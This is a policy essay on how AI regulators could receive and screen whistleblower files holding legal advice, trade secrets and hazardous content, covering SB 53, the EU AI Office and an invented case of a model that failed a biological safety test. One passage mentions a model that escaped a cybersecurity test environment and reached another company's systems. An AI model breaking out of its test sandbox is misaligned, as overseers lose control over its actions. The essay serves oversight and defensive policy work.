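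No AI regulator appears to have publicly described what whistleblowers send it, so the table is based on the kinds of records AI companies keep and the harms that other agencies guard against.

| Item | Whom it could harm if it spread | Is the warning clear without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety test report | The company; also the public, if the report quotes prompts that defeat the safeguards | No, but the scores and methods are usually enough without the quoted examples |
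| Internal messages | The people named in them, and the whistleblower | Usually, unless the issue is what managers knew |
| Legal advice | The company, as privilege holder | Almost always |
| Training methods | The company; also the public, if the methods make models more dangerous | Usually, unless the training itself is the problem |
| Source code | The company; also its users, if attackers find a flaw | Usually, with a short extract |
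| Model weights | The company and the public | Almost always |
| User conversations | The users | Usually, from counts and disguised extracts |
| Dangerous biological or cyber detail | The public | Sometimes not |

The engineer could often submit a number instead of a sensitive item. California's main AI safety law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the complaint is that a company understated this total to escape the law, the regulator needs the total and the records that support it, but not the methods that make the model good.

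Internal messages are harder to replace as evidence of who knew what. A note saying that the head of safety knew about the result is weaker evidence than the message in which the head of safety asks a colleague to leave it out.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a full copy can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. A regulator would learn very little from them, because nobody can see a danger by reading the numbers. Copying them could also cause the kind of accident the whistleblower wants to prevent. Under SB 53's employment provisions, taking a model's weights without authority is a "critical safety incident" if it results in death, injury, or damage to or loss of property. A whistleblower who wants to show that the company guards its weights badly would do better to send the access logs.

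Deleting names from user conversations may not be enough to protect users' identities, because someone who has told a chatbot about an illness, an employer and a small town is easy to recognize.

A single document may also contain several of these items. The test report may reproduce the dangerous answers in an appendix, and a message thread may contain the lawyer's opinion followed by a block of code. A screener who can only release or withhold whole documents would have to either withhold the report's warning or pass on the dangerous answers with it.

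### When the dangerous detail is the evidence

The transcripts are the hardest item in the folder to handle. If a filter team removes them, investigators have only the engineer's word that the model gave correct instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen. The company can reply that the instructions were wrong, or that anyone could have found them in a library.

Under SB 53, the case may depend on those replies. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. But the law excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. To find out whether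 the exclusion applies, someone has to compare the transcripts with the published literature in detail, especially the passages that a screener would most want to black out, because they decide the question.

A biologist could read the transcripts and give investigators a statement to use instead, confirming that the instructions work and go beyond anything published. Investigators would then depend on one person's judgment, which the company would want to challenge. Showing the transcripts to the company would add less danger than showing them to anyone else, since its own model generated them, but it could reveal who copied them.

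In cybersecurity, the best proof of a weakness may be a working attack. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with one of its models. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improves on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic described both in detail because neither affected a system in use.

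*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains how outsiders can check such results. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so the finder can send the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers keys. The AES result is only a speedup, which is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert may still need to confirm that the theorem expresses the right claim.

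If a similar attack worked on a system in use, the code for it would be both the quickest proof of the whistleblower's claim and the most dangerous file to leak. An agency could avoid receiving the code by creating a new key and asking the whistleblower to break it. That works only if the whistleblower can run the attack, and an employee who has only seen a presentation about it can't. There is no equally safe test for the biological instructions, because the most direct one would be to make the pathogen.

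### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic published the HAWK and AES attacks, but a little over four months later it withheld the details of a broadly similar discovery. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

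They also withheld the exact dates of discovery without explaining why. Knowing how long the work took might help someone estimate how hard it would be to repeat.

The companies still gave a warning that people could act on. They urged everyone to switch quickly to the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses, and they brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. The warning works without the dangerous detail because an engineer at a bank, for example, can replace an old cipher without knowing how to break it.

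Because of that separation, outsiders couldn't judge the danger for themselves. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but a reader can't check that from the statement.

Secrecy may not protect the findings for long either. As Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out, the weaknesses have always been there and American labs are not the only ones doing research. Withholding the method gives people time to replace the vulnerable systems. Similarly, a regulator that quarantines a dangerous file gains little unless it uses the time to fix the problem.

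The companies reported these findings themselves, so no regulator had to screen an insider's account of them. If an employee had believed that a company was understating the danger, they would have had to identify the algorithm and explain how fast the attack ran to be convincing. Even the algorithm's name could tell an attacker where to look, so making the report safe would require blacking out the name as well as the method, which might leave a regulator with nothing to investigate.

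SB 53 might not protect that employee. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, concludes that a cyberattack directed by a person falls outside the definition, however large it is. An employee worried about criminals using the method would probably need protection from another law, such as securities rules if the company had misled investors.

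### The European AI Office

A reporting channel can protect the whistleblower, keep the submission confidential, and screen it before investigators read it. AI laws cover retaliation at length and confidentiality more briefly. As of December 2026, neither the European nor the Californian rules contain a procedure for separating privileged or hazardous content from the rest of the submission.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to AI companies, including contractors and shareholders. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that whistleblowers can attach documents and use a secure inbox to answer questions without giving their names. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to report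 on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The whistleblower now has legal protection as well as anonymity. The European Union's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026, the general start date set by *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that someone working in California can use the tool but won't get the EU's protection against retaliation.

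According to AIWI, three dedicated staff receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI isn't a fully independent source, because it advised the office while the office was drafting these policies. It also acknowledges that it can't verify how the policies work in practice.

Limiting the first readers to three would be a good start for a screen, but the office has described the limit as a way to protect people. The European Commission's official page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, refers to internal procedures for protecting identities and invites supporting documents. It has no instructions to leave out legal advice or dangerous detail, and it doesn't state whether anyone checks attachments before investigators open them. Three people would also be unlikely to know enough about legal privilege, biology and cybersecurity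 to sort the engineer's folder without help.

The same folder could also arrive through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, where the office accepts complaints from the public. People must identify themselves to use it, but they can attach documents just as they can in the whistleblower tool. A screen that covered only the whistleblower tool would miss documents sent this way.

AIWI expects the AI Office to refer cases outside its remit to national channels, and these referrals create further copies of the file. The Luxembourg government's whistleblowing office, for example, applies the Whistleblower Directive's limit on disclosing trade secrets, which restricts where the file goes next. An official there could still open the transcripts.

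The European Union's *Article 78 Confidentiality* is the AI Act's main rule on handling the file itself and has applied since August 2025. The Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the act must protect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets, source code and classified information. They must also protect public and national security interests, which could cover the dangerous transcripts. Authorities must have effective cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need. They can still issue warnings, so a regulator can't use confidentiality as a reason to withhold one.

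Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess a risk and use their powers. This rule does little to limit what a whistleblower sends, because nobody requested it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes how the act sends different information to authorities, to businesses that build on a model, and to the public. The more sensitive parts go to fewer people, under confidentiality. That system relies on companies to prepare a suitable version for each audience. When an insider sends a company's raw files, the authority has to sort them itself.

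Article 78 sets stricter rules for the technical documentation of certain high-risk AI systems when police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers. The documentation must stay on those authorities' premises. Regulators can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. No equivalent rule requires security clearance to read a private company's transcript on biological weapons.

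### California

SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

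Contractors, the people most likely to hold dangerous transcripts, may have the least protection. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors to test their models by trying to provoke harmful answers, and that California's protections cover only employees. A contractor might argue in court that a long, full-time engagement amounts to employment, but would have to risk sending the material before the court decided.

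It can also be hard to tell who may receive a report. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and even whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. A whistleblower who is unsure who the proper recipient is can't easily find out whether that office can safely accept hazardous content.

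The legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, explaining that disclosing them might threaten public safety. An ordinary engineer's report under the general whistleblower law doesn't clearly fall within that exemption, though others may apply.

The rules for sharing reports within government are looser. The Attorney General may send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when doing so. The act doesn't require the office to remove anything from the report first or to check that the recipient can store it safely. LawAI also notes that the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline is supposed to refer reports to the appropriate authority, so copies may be shared routinely.

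SB 53's tightest restriction on access applies to reports about companies' internal use of their models. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. This rule binds the emergency office, but the law directs covered employees to the Attorney General. California therefore has a stricter written rule for company-edited summaries than for the raw transcripts an engineer might send.

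The emergency office runs another channel that asks for much less. Developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The act requires the form to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Someone who answers only those questions will send little excess material. But the office must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's. A short statement also won't be enough to settle a dispute over whether biological instructions work.

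An insider could avoid sending some confidential material by pointing to redactions in the company's published documents. SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full text for five years. The engineer could tell the Attorney General that a particular redacted paragraph hides a failed test, without attaching the paragraph. Investigators would then know what to ask for, and the company would have been legally required to keep it.

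From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or an employee's confidentiality. LawAI argues that both the Attorney General and the emergency office need specialist expertise to evaluate AI risks. They would need the same expertise to spot a dangerous passage in an attachment.

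### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, mainly requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't create a separate channel for employees, so an insider would rely on New York's general whistleblower law. LawAI considers that law broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers that break no law. It protects the person who reports, but was not written to address hazardous attachments.

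The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is also mainly about retaliation. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who tell federal agencies, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law, serious dangers to the public, or security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. That version has no procedure for screening or storing any material they submit.

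Screening would be very important for the security reports, because a convincing account of how someone could steal a model's weights could also be used to steal them. Under the bill, an employee could send that account to any member of Congress, whose staff might open it on an ordinary office computer.

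## How could an AI regulator screen a submission and still act on the warning?

Several authors have proposed an official channel for AI whistleblowers, but they discuss who should receive a report much more than who should open the files. Bullock and Arnold's (2025) comments to experts advising the state, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, recommended a secure hotline or office with procedures for "receiving, processing, sharing, and acting upon disclosures", but left the state to write those procedures. The experts' final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), discusses secure and possibly anonymous reporting channels.

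The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* says the job should ideally go to an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, add that the agency needs technical AI expertise, or ready access to it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how to attract tips and explicitly excluded how to process them.

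An AI regulator could fill this gap with practices that prosecutors, tax officials, nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies already use. Most of the steps have a precedent, but nobody appears to have run them in sequence on an AI company's files, so the full procedure is untested.

### Before anyone opens a file

The regulator's online form should ask for a description first and keep the upload page locked. In perhaps 500 words, the sender explains what happened, how they know, whether anyone is in danger now, and what kinds of files they hold. California's incident form already asks for a "short and plain statement", and New York's will too under a law that takes effect in January 2027, according to the risk-management publisher IRMI. AIWI similarly advises people approaching Psst, an organization that offers whistleblowers legal advice, to describe their concern in the first message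 but include no documents.

A description of the problem is often enough for a regulator to start with. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test through an unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this could have warned a regulator that the test environment was weak without attaching instructions for escaping it.

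An intake officer replies through a secure inbox, explaining how to deliver the files and which ones to leave out. The sender can almost always leave out model weights and legal advice. Some trade secrets can be left out too, because, as *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) points out, a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret even if the testing process is. The officer must not ask for files the sender doesn't yet have, because under the "one bite" rule that the IRS follows, that request could turn the sender into a government agent. A sender who already has the files and fears losing them should be able to upload everything immediately.

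Uploaded files go into quarantine on an isolated system, which calculates a hash for each one, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents that changes if even one letter does. If the company later accuses the regulator of altering a test result, staff can recalculate the hash to show that the file hasn't changed since it arrived, though not that it was genuine to begin with. Forensic examiners use hashes routinely, and agencies isolate spilled classified files in much the same way. The regulator should keep the hashes private, because the company could otherwise use them to search its own computers for matching files and find out who had copied them.

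There is also a precedent for leaving a whistleblower's files unopened. Psst runs a digital safe where people can send a report straight to its lawyers, store it privately with a date stamp, or keep it encrypted until it matches someone else's. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which helped build the safe, explains that the safe unlocks matching reports only when enough people have reported the same company and subject. A regulator should also keep reports encrypted, but it should not require several matching reports before opening them, since a failed safety test may have only one witness willing to report it.

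The intake officer reads only the description, then decides how urgent the case is and which reviewers it needs. This role is new, since the NRC has a coordinator who files everything an informant sends and the IRS has a specialist who reads the submission. An officer who has seen only the description can talk freely to investigators. If the sender has pasted legal advice or a dangerous procedure into the description, the officer should stop reading and pass it to the right reviewer.

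### Three reviewers, four decisions

The sender's list, the folder names and simple search software on the isolated system should be enough to divide the files among three reviewers. The reviewers do not work on the investigation and communicate with investigators only in writing.

The legal reviewer looks for privileged material, as the IRS's separate lawyer does. The proprietary reviewer follows the EPA's approach to confidential formulas. Investigators may usually read trade secrets, so this reviewer mainly labels files to stop them from spreading, and withholds only what the case doesn't need. The hazard reviewer is a biologist or a cybersecurity specialist, depending on the file. Intelligence agencies also use experts to recognize secrets, but no AI regulator has described having such a reviewer.

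*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions an AI model should refuse, distinguishes between rare knowledge related to catastrophic risks, research with notable potential for misuse, and ordinary biology. The ordinary group includes harmless questions about alarming subjects. A hazard reviewer could use those examples to avoid withholding a page merely because it names a pathogen.

For each file, the reviewer chooses one of four decisions:

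- **Release:** investigators get the whole file.
- **Redact:** investigators get the file with some passages removed.
- **Describe:** investigators get a written account of the facts, and the file stays in quarantine.
- **Seal:** investigators learn at most that the file exists, and nobody opens it again without a senior official's approval.

Reviewers should choose the least restrictive decision that prevents the harm. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, gave an automated moderator nearly the same rule. The moderator had to allow, warn, redact or refuse, without repeating any biological detail. In part of the study, a danger score from 0 to 1 determined the action, with redaction starting at 0.45 and refusal at 0.70. A regulator couldn't score all its files on one scale, because a lawyer's letter may be harmless to the public but still off limits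 to investigators.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for researchers who must balance openness against the need to protect dangerous information and commercial secrets. It also proposes a procedure for deciding disputes about hazards. These proposals are for research rather than whistleblower tips, but the regulator faces much the same choice.

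The reviewer should also record a reason for every redaction, as SB 53 requires developers to do when they redact their published safety documents. A similar New York rule takes effect in January, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

### From the reviewers to the investigators

When investigators can't see a file, the hazard reviewer writes a substitute statement, much like an intelligence agency's tearline, and a second expert checks it against the original. The experts should state how confident they are and what kinds of detail they have left out, and investigators should be able to send written questions. US judges approve substitutes for classified evidence in a similar way, but nobody has published an example for dangerous output from an AI model.

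Investigators then ask the company for the same facts, as the NRC does with its licensees. The person who drafts the request must not have read any withheld file. If the company hands over its own copy of the test report, the regulator can rely on that copy, and the company has had a chance to claim privilege.

The quarantine system logs who opened each file, when, and for how long. In the InComm case, there was no record of how long each file stayed open, so what the lawyer had read was open to dispute.

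Investigators and the sender can appeal a decision to someone who took no part in it, and so can the company once it knows about the files. Privilege disputes should go to a judge where the law allows it. Existing committees that control access to biological data are a poor model for appeals. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes committees of government employees who screen requests for human genetic data, and warns that their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

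The regulator should keep one sealed copy of the dangerous files until the case ends, because a court may want to check the substitute statement against them. It should then destroy the files but keep their hashes, the log and the substitute statement. It should also return privileged files to the company if it can do so without exposing the sender, and otherwise keep them sealed. Agencies have long experience of erasing spilled secrets, but there is no tested timetable for erasing evidence that came from an AI company.

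### Sixty files from an invented company

Suppose an AI company called Larkfield releases a model called Heron on March 2. Both are invented. A few weeks later, a regulator receives this description:

> Larkfield released Heron on March 2. In February, Heron failed the company's own test for help with biological weapons, but the published safety summary reports a pass. I have 60 files, including lawyers' memos, training code and a transcript that could help someone cause serious harm.

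The sender expects to lose access soon and uploads everything. The table shows who opens the files and what reaches the investigators.

| Files | Number | Who opens them | Decision | What investigators get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | 22 | Legal reviewer | Release 20, redact 2 | Everything except two passages that quote a lawyer |
| Test records | 9 | Hazard reviewer | Release 6, redact 3 | Scores, methods and dates, without Heron's dangerous answers |
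| Training code | 18 | Proprietary reviewer | Describe 1, seal 17 | One sentence about which version Larkfield tested |
| Legal memos | 7 | Legal reviewer | Seal 7 | A note that seven legal files exist |
| Transcript | 1 | Hazard reviewer and a second expert | Describe 1 | A substitute statement |
| Staff records | 3 | Legal reviewer | Seal 3, then delete | Nothing |

The intake officer opens none of the 60 files. The investigators receive 31 of them in whole or in part, and only two people read the transcript.

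One of the seven legal memos is a launch timetable that someone copied to a lawyer. It probably isn't privileged, but Larkfield isn't there to argue otherwise, so the reviewer keeps it sealed until a judge can decide. The investigators can proceed without it because one of the released messages shows a manager asking a colleague to leave the failed test out of the safety summary.

The hazard reviewer and the second expert agree on this statement about the transcript and the one useful code file:

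> In one recorded session, Heron answered questions about producing a biological agent that could cause mass casualties. Two experts read the answers separately. Both think the answers are correct, as far as anyone can tell without an experiment. The first expert searched for 12 hours and found no public source for one important part of them. The second thinks a skilled reader could piece that part together from published papers. A settings file shows that the version tested in February is the one released on March 2. We have left out the agent's name, the questions, the answers and the code. We have not considered whether Larkfield broke the law. Investigators may send us written questions.

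The statement has to include the experts' disagreement, because leaving it out would make the case look stronger than it is. Under SB 53, Larkfield could argue that the information was already public, so the second expert's doubt may be Larkfield's best defense.

### The first day and the first month

Within an hour or two, the intake officer can read the description and phone a senior safety official. The official can confirm without the files that Heron is on sale and that Larkfield's summary reports a pass. Meanwhile, the hazard reviewer opens the test records and the transcript first. By evening, the reviewer can tell the official in writing that the records show a failed test and that the transcript looks dangerous.

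The official can then phone Larkfield, ask for Heron's biological test results, and urge the company to block such answers while it checks, and can also send a short alert to the government's own biosecurity specialists. Whether the regulator can order Larkfield to withdraw Heron depends on its legal powers, but it can make the request within 24 hours either way. The NRC makes this kind of call even when it could expose an informant. Before phoning Larkfield, the official should use the inbox to ask the sender how many people knew about the failed test, but shouldn't wait long for an answer.

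The reviewers should finish all 60 files within 30 days. The investigators can compare the February scores with the published summary and send Larkfield a formal request covering every biological test of every model since January 1. They can also interview the people who approved the release.

Because Heron is on sale, the regulator could also have a specialist who has never seen the transcript test the model with their own questions. If Heron gives similar answers, the regulator has evidence that doesn't come from the sender's files, and Larkfield will find it much harder to claim the evidence is tainted or to identify the sender. A clean result would prove less, since Larkfield may have changed the model after the phone call. The test may also produce new dangerous transcripts, which the regulator would have to quarantine too.

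By the end of the month, the regulator may know enough to issue a public warning. It could announce that Heron gives dangerous biological help and that the published summary was wrong, without naming the agent or mentioning a whistleblower.

### Where the procedure could fail

Waiting for the reviewers to finish with quarantined files could cost lives in an emergency, so the description goes to a safety official before anyone opens a file. A busy office might still leave the description unread for a week. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. The EU AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days, which is fine for most complaints but much too slow for Heron. An AI regulator therefore needs someone on call at night and on weekends.

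A quick reply also matters to the sender. In at least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the information.

Cautious reviewers might also black out so much that the warning disappears. In the Avenatti case, nobody on the filter team was responsible for finding what the defense needed. The regulator should therefore also require each reviewer to look for facts that support or undermine the allegation. It can also show the substitute statement to the sender, who has already read the transcript and can point out anything important that is missing. It could do this through a tool like the European Commission's, which already lets anonymous whistleblowers answer follow-up questions, although nobody seems to have used one this way. The sender may push for stronger wording than the evidence supports, so the second expert should decide the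 final wording.

There may not be enough independent experts, though a rough calculation suggests that the regulator wouldn't need many. Suppose it gets 200 submissions a year, each with ten technical files that take half an hour each to check. That is 1,000 hours, less than one full-time job. If every submission also contained a transcript that two experts had to check for 12 hours each, the total would rise to 5,800 hours, or more than three full-time jobs. If only one submission in ten had such a transcript, the total would be 1,480 hours, and one specialist could nearly cover it.

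These numbers are guesses, because no AI regulator has published its own, but they suggest that comparing transcripts with the scientific literature takes far more time than sorting files. Several regulators could share a list of approved experts to do the comparison. AIWI's Third Opinion service already puts insiders' questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information, and the insider and the service choose the experts together.

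Many of those experts will have ties to the industry. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. A former engineer may therefore own a large stake in the company under review, or in a rival that would benefit from its troubles. The regulator should exclude anyone with a financial interest in either, and should never let a rival's consultant open training code. The transcript is easier to assign because judging it takes a biologist, who may never have worked for an AI company. Since a strict rule will shrink an already small pool of experts, the regulator may have to accept some past ties, provided that the expert discloses them and the second expert doesn't share them.

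The regulator might also use screening software made by the company it is investigating. If it sent the files to Larkfield's AI service, it would give Larkfield the whistleblower's documents. Even if the regulator ran Larkfield's model on its own computers, the model could be bad at recognizing evidence against Larkfield, and it would be hard to tell whether this was accidental or deliberate. The regulator should use another developer's model on an isolated system, as Larooij and Graus did with theirs. The model should be allowed to suggest a reviewer but never to release a file.

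A model from any company may refuse to process a transcript about a biological weapon. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* recorded unusable answers from the moderator as failures instead of converting them into decisions. A regulator should do the same and send the affected files to a person.

Asking the company for the facts could reveal the source. If only five people at Larkfield saw the February result, a question about that test will put all five under suspicion. The regulator can instead ask for the evidence behind every claim in Larkfield's published summary, which an official might do without a tip. Asking several developers the same question would hide the source better, but the EU's AI Act lets authorities demand only the data they strictly need, so a decoy request would be hard to justify. The sender should be able to comment on the wording of the request but can't have a veto when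 the public is in danger, and the submission form should make that clear before they send anything.

The objection about the hazard reviewer is the most serious. A filter attorney can decide that a letter is privileged without deciding whether the company committed fraud. But the allegation here is that Heron gives dangerous answers, so a hazard reviewer who seals the transcript as dangerous has more or less found the allegation true.

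The best reply is to give the two questions to different people. The hazard reviewer decides only how to store the transcript, and treats it as dangerous if there is any reasonable chance that it is. The second expert joins the investigating team, reads the transcript in a secure room, and judges whether the answers work and whether they were already public. This is legally safe because reading hazardous content doesn't taint a case the way reading privileged advice does. It also keeps the number of readers small, since the investigating team adds only one expert.

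This makes the second expert a potential witness, whom Larkfield can question. That expert may see the transcript but not the legal memos. Larkfield will probably want its own expert to read the transcript too. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety test for AI models, offers an example of how to control that access. Researchers who want its unredacted high-risk material may have to explain their purpose and how they will protect the data, and may get only the minimum they need. They should also agree not to share the material.

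### A version for a small office

A state agency may have only a general whistleblower portal and a few lawyers. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to use the office's existing portal, where they can stay anonymous, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Two months later, the office set up a special AI unit, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). A smaller state might never afford such a unit.

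| Task | Full version | Small office |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving files | Description first, then upload to quarantine | Description only, with files by arrangement |
| Legal review | Dedicated reviewer | A lawyer borrowed from another department |
| Trade secrets | Dedicated reviewer | The same lawyer labels them |
| Dangerous content | Own specialists and secure room | A partner agency receives and reads it |
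| Decisions | Release, redact, describe or seal | Release or seal |
| Getting the facts | Screened files, company request and independent test | Mostly the company request |

The small office's best protection is to avoid receiving files it can't handle. It could still phone Larkfield on the first day, because the description alone would justify the call. But it would depend much more on the company's answers. It would also have to seal a whole test report to withhold one appendix, because it would have only two decisions available.

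The dangerous transcript would also stay with the sender until a partner agency could collect it. A home laptop is a worse place for it than a regulator's quarantine, so the office should arrange that partnership before inviting reports. The agreement should cover who collects the file, who may read it, and how soon the partner must write a substitute statement.

Even a small office should keep two parts of the full version. It should log every file it opens, which takes almost no effort. It should also permanently keep the borrowed lawyer off the investigation, because in an office of five people the easiest mistake is to ask the only person who has read the file what was in it.
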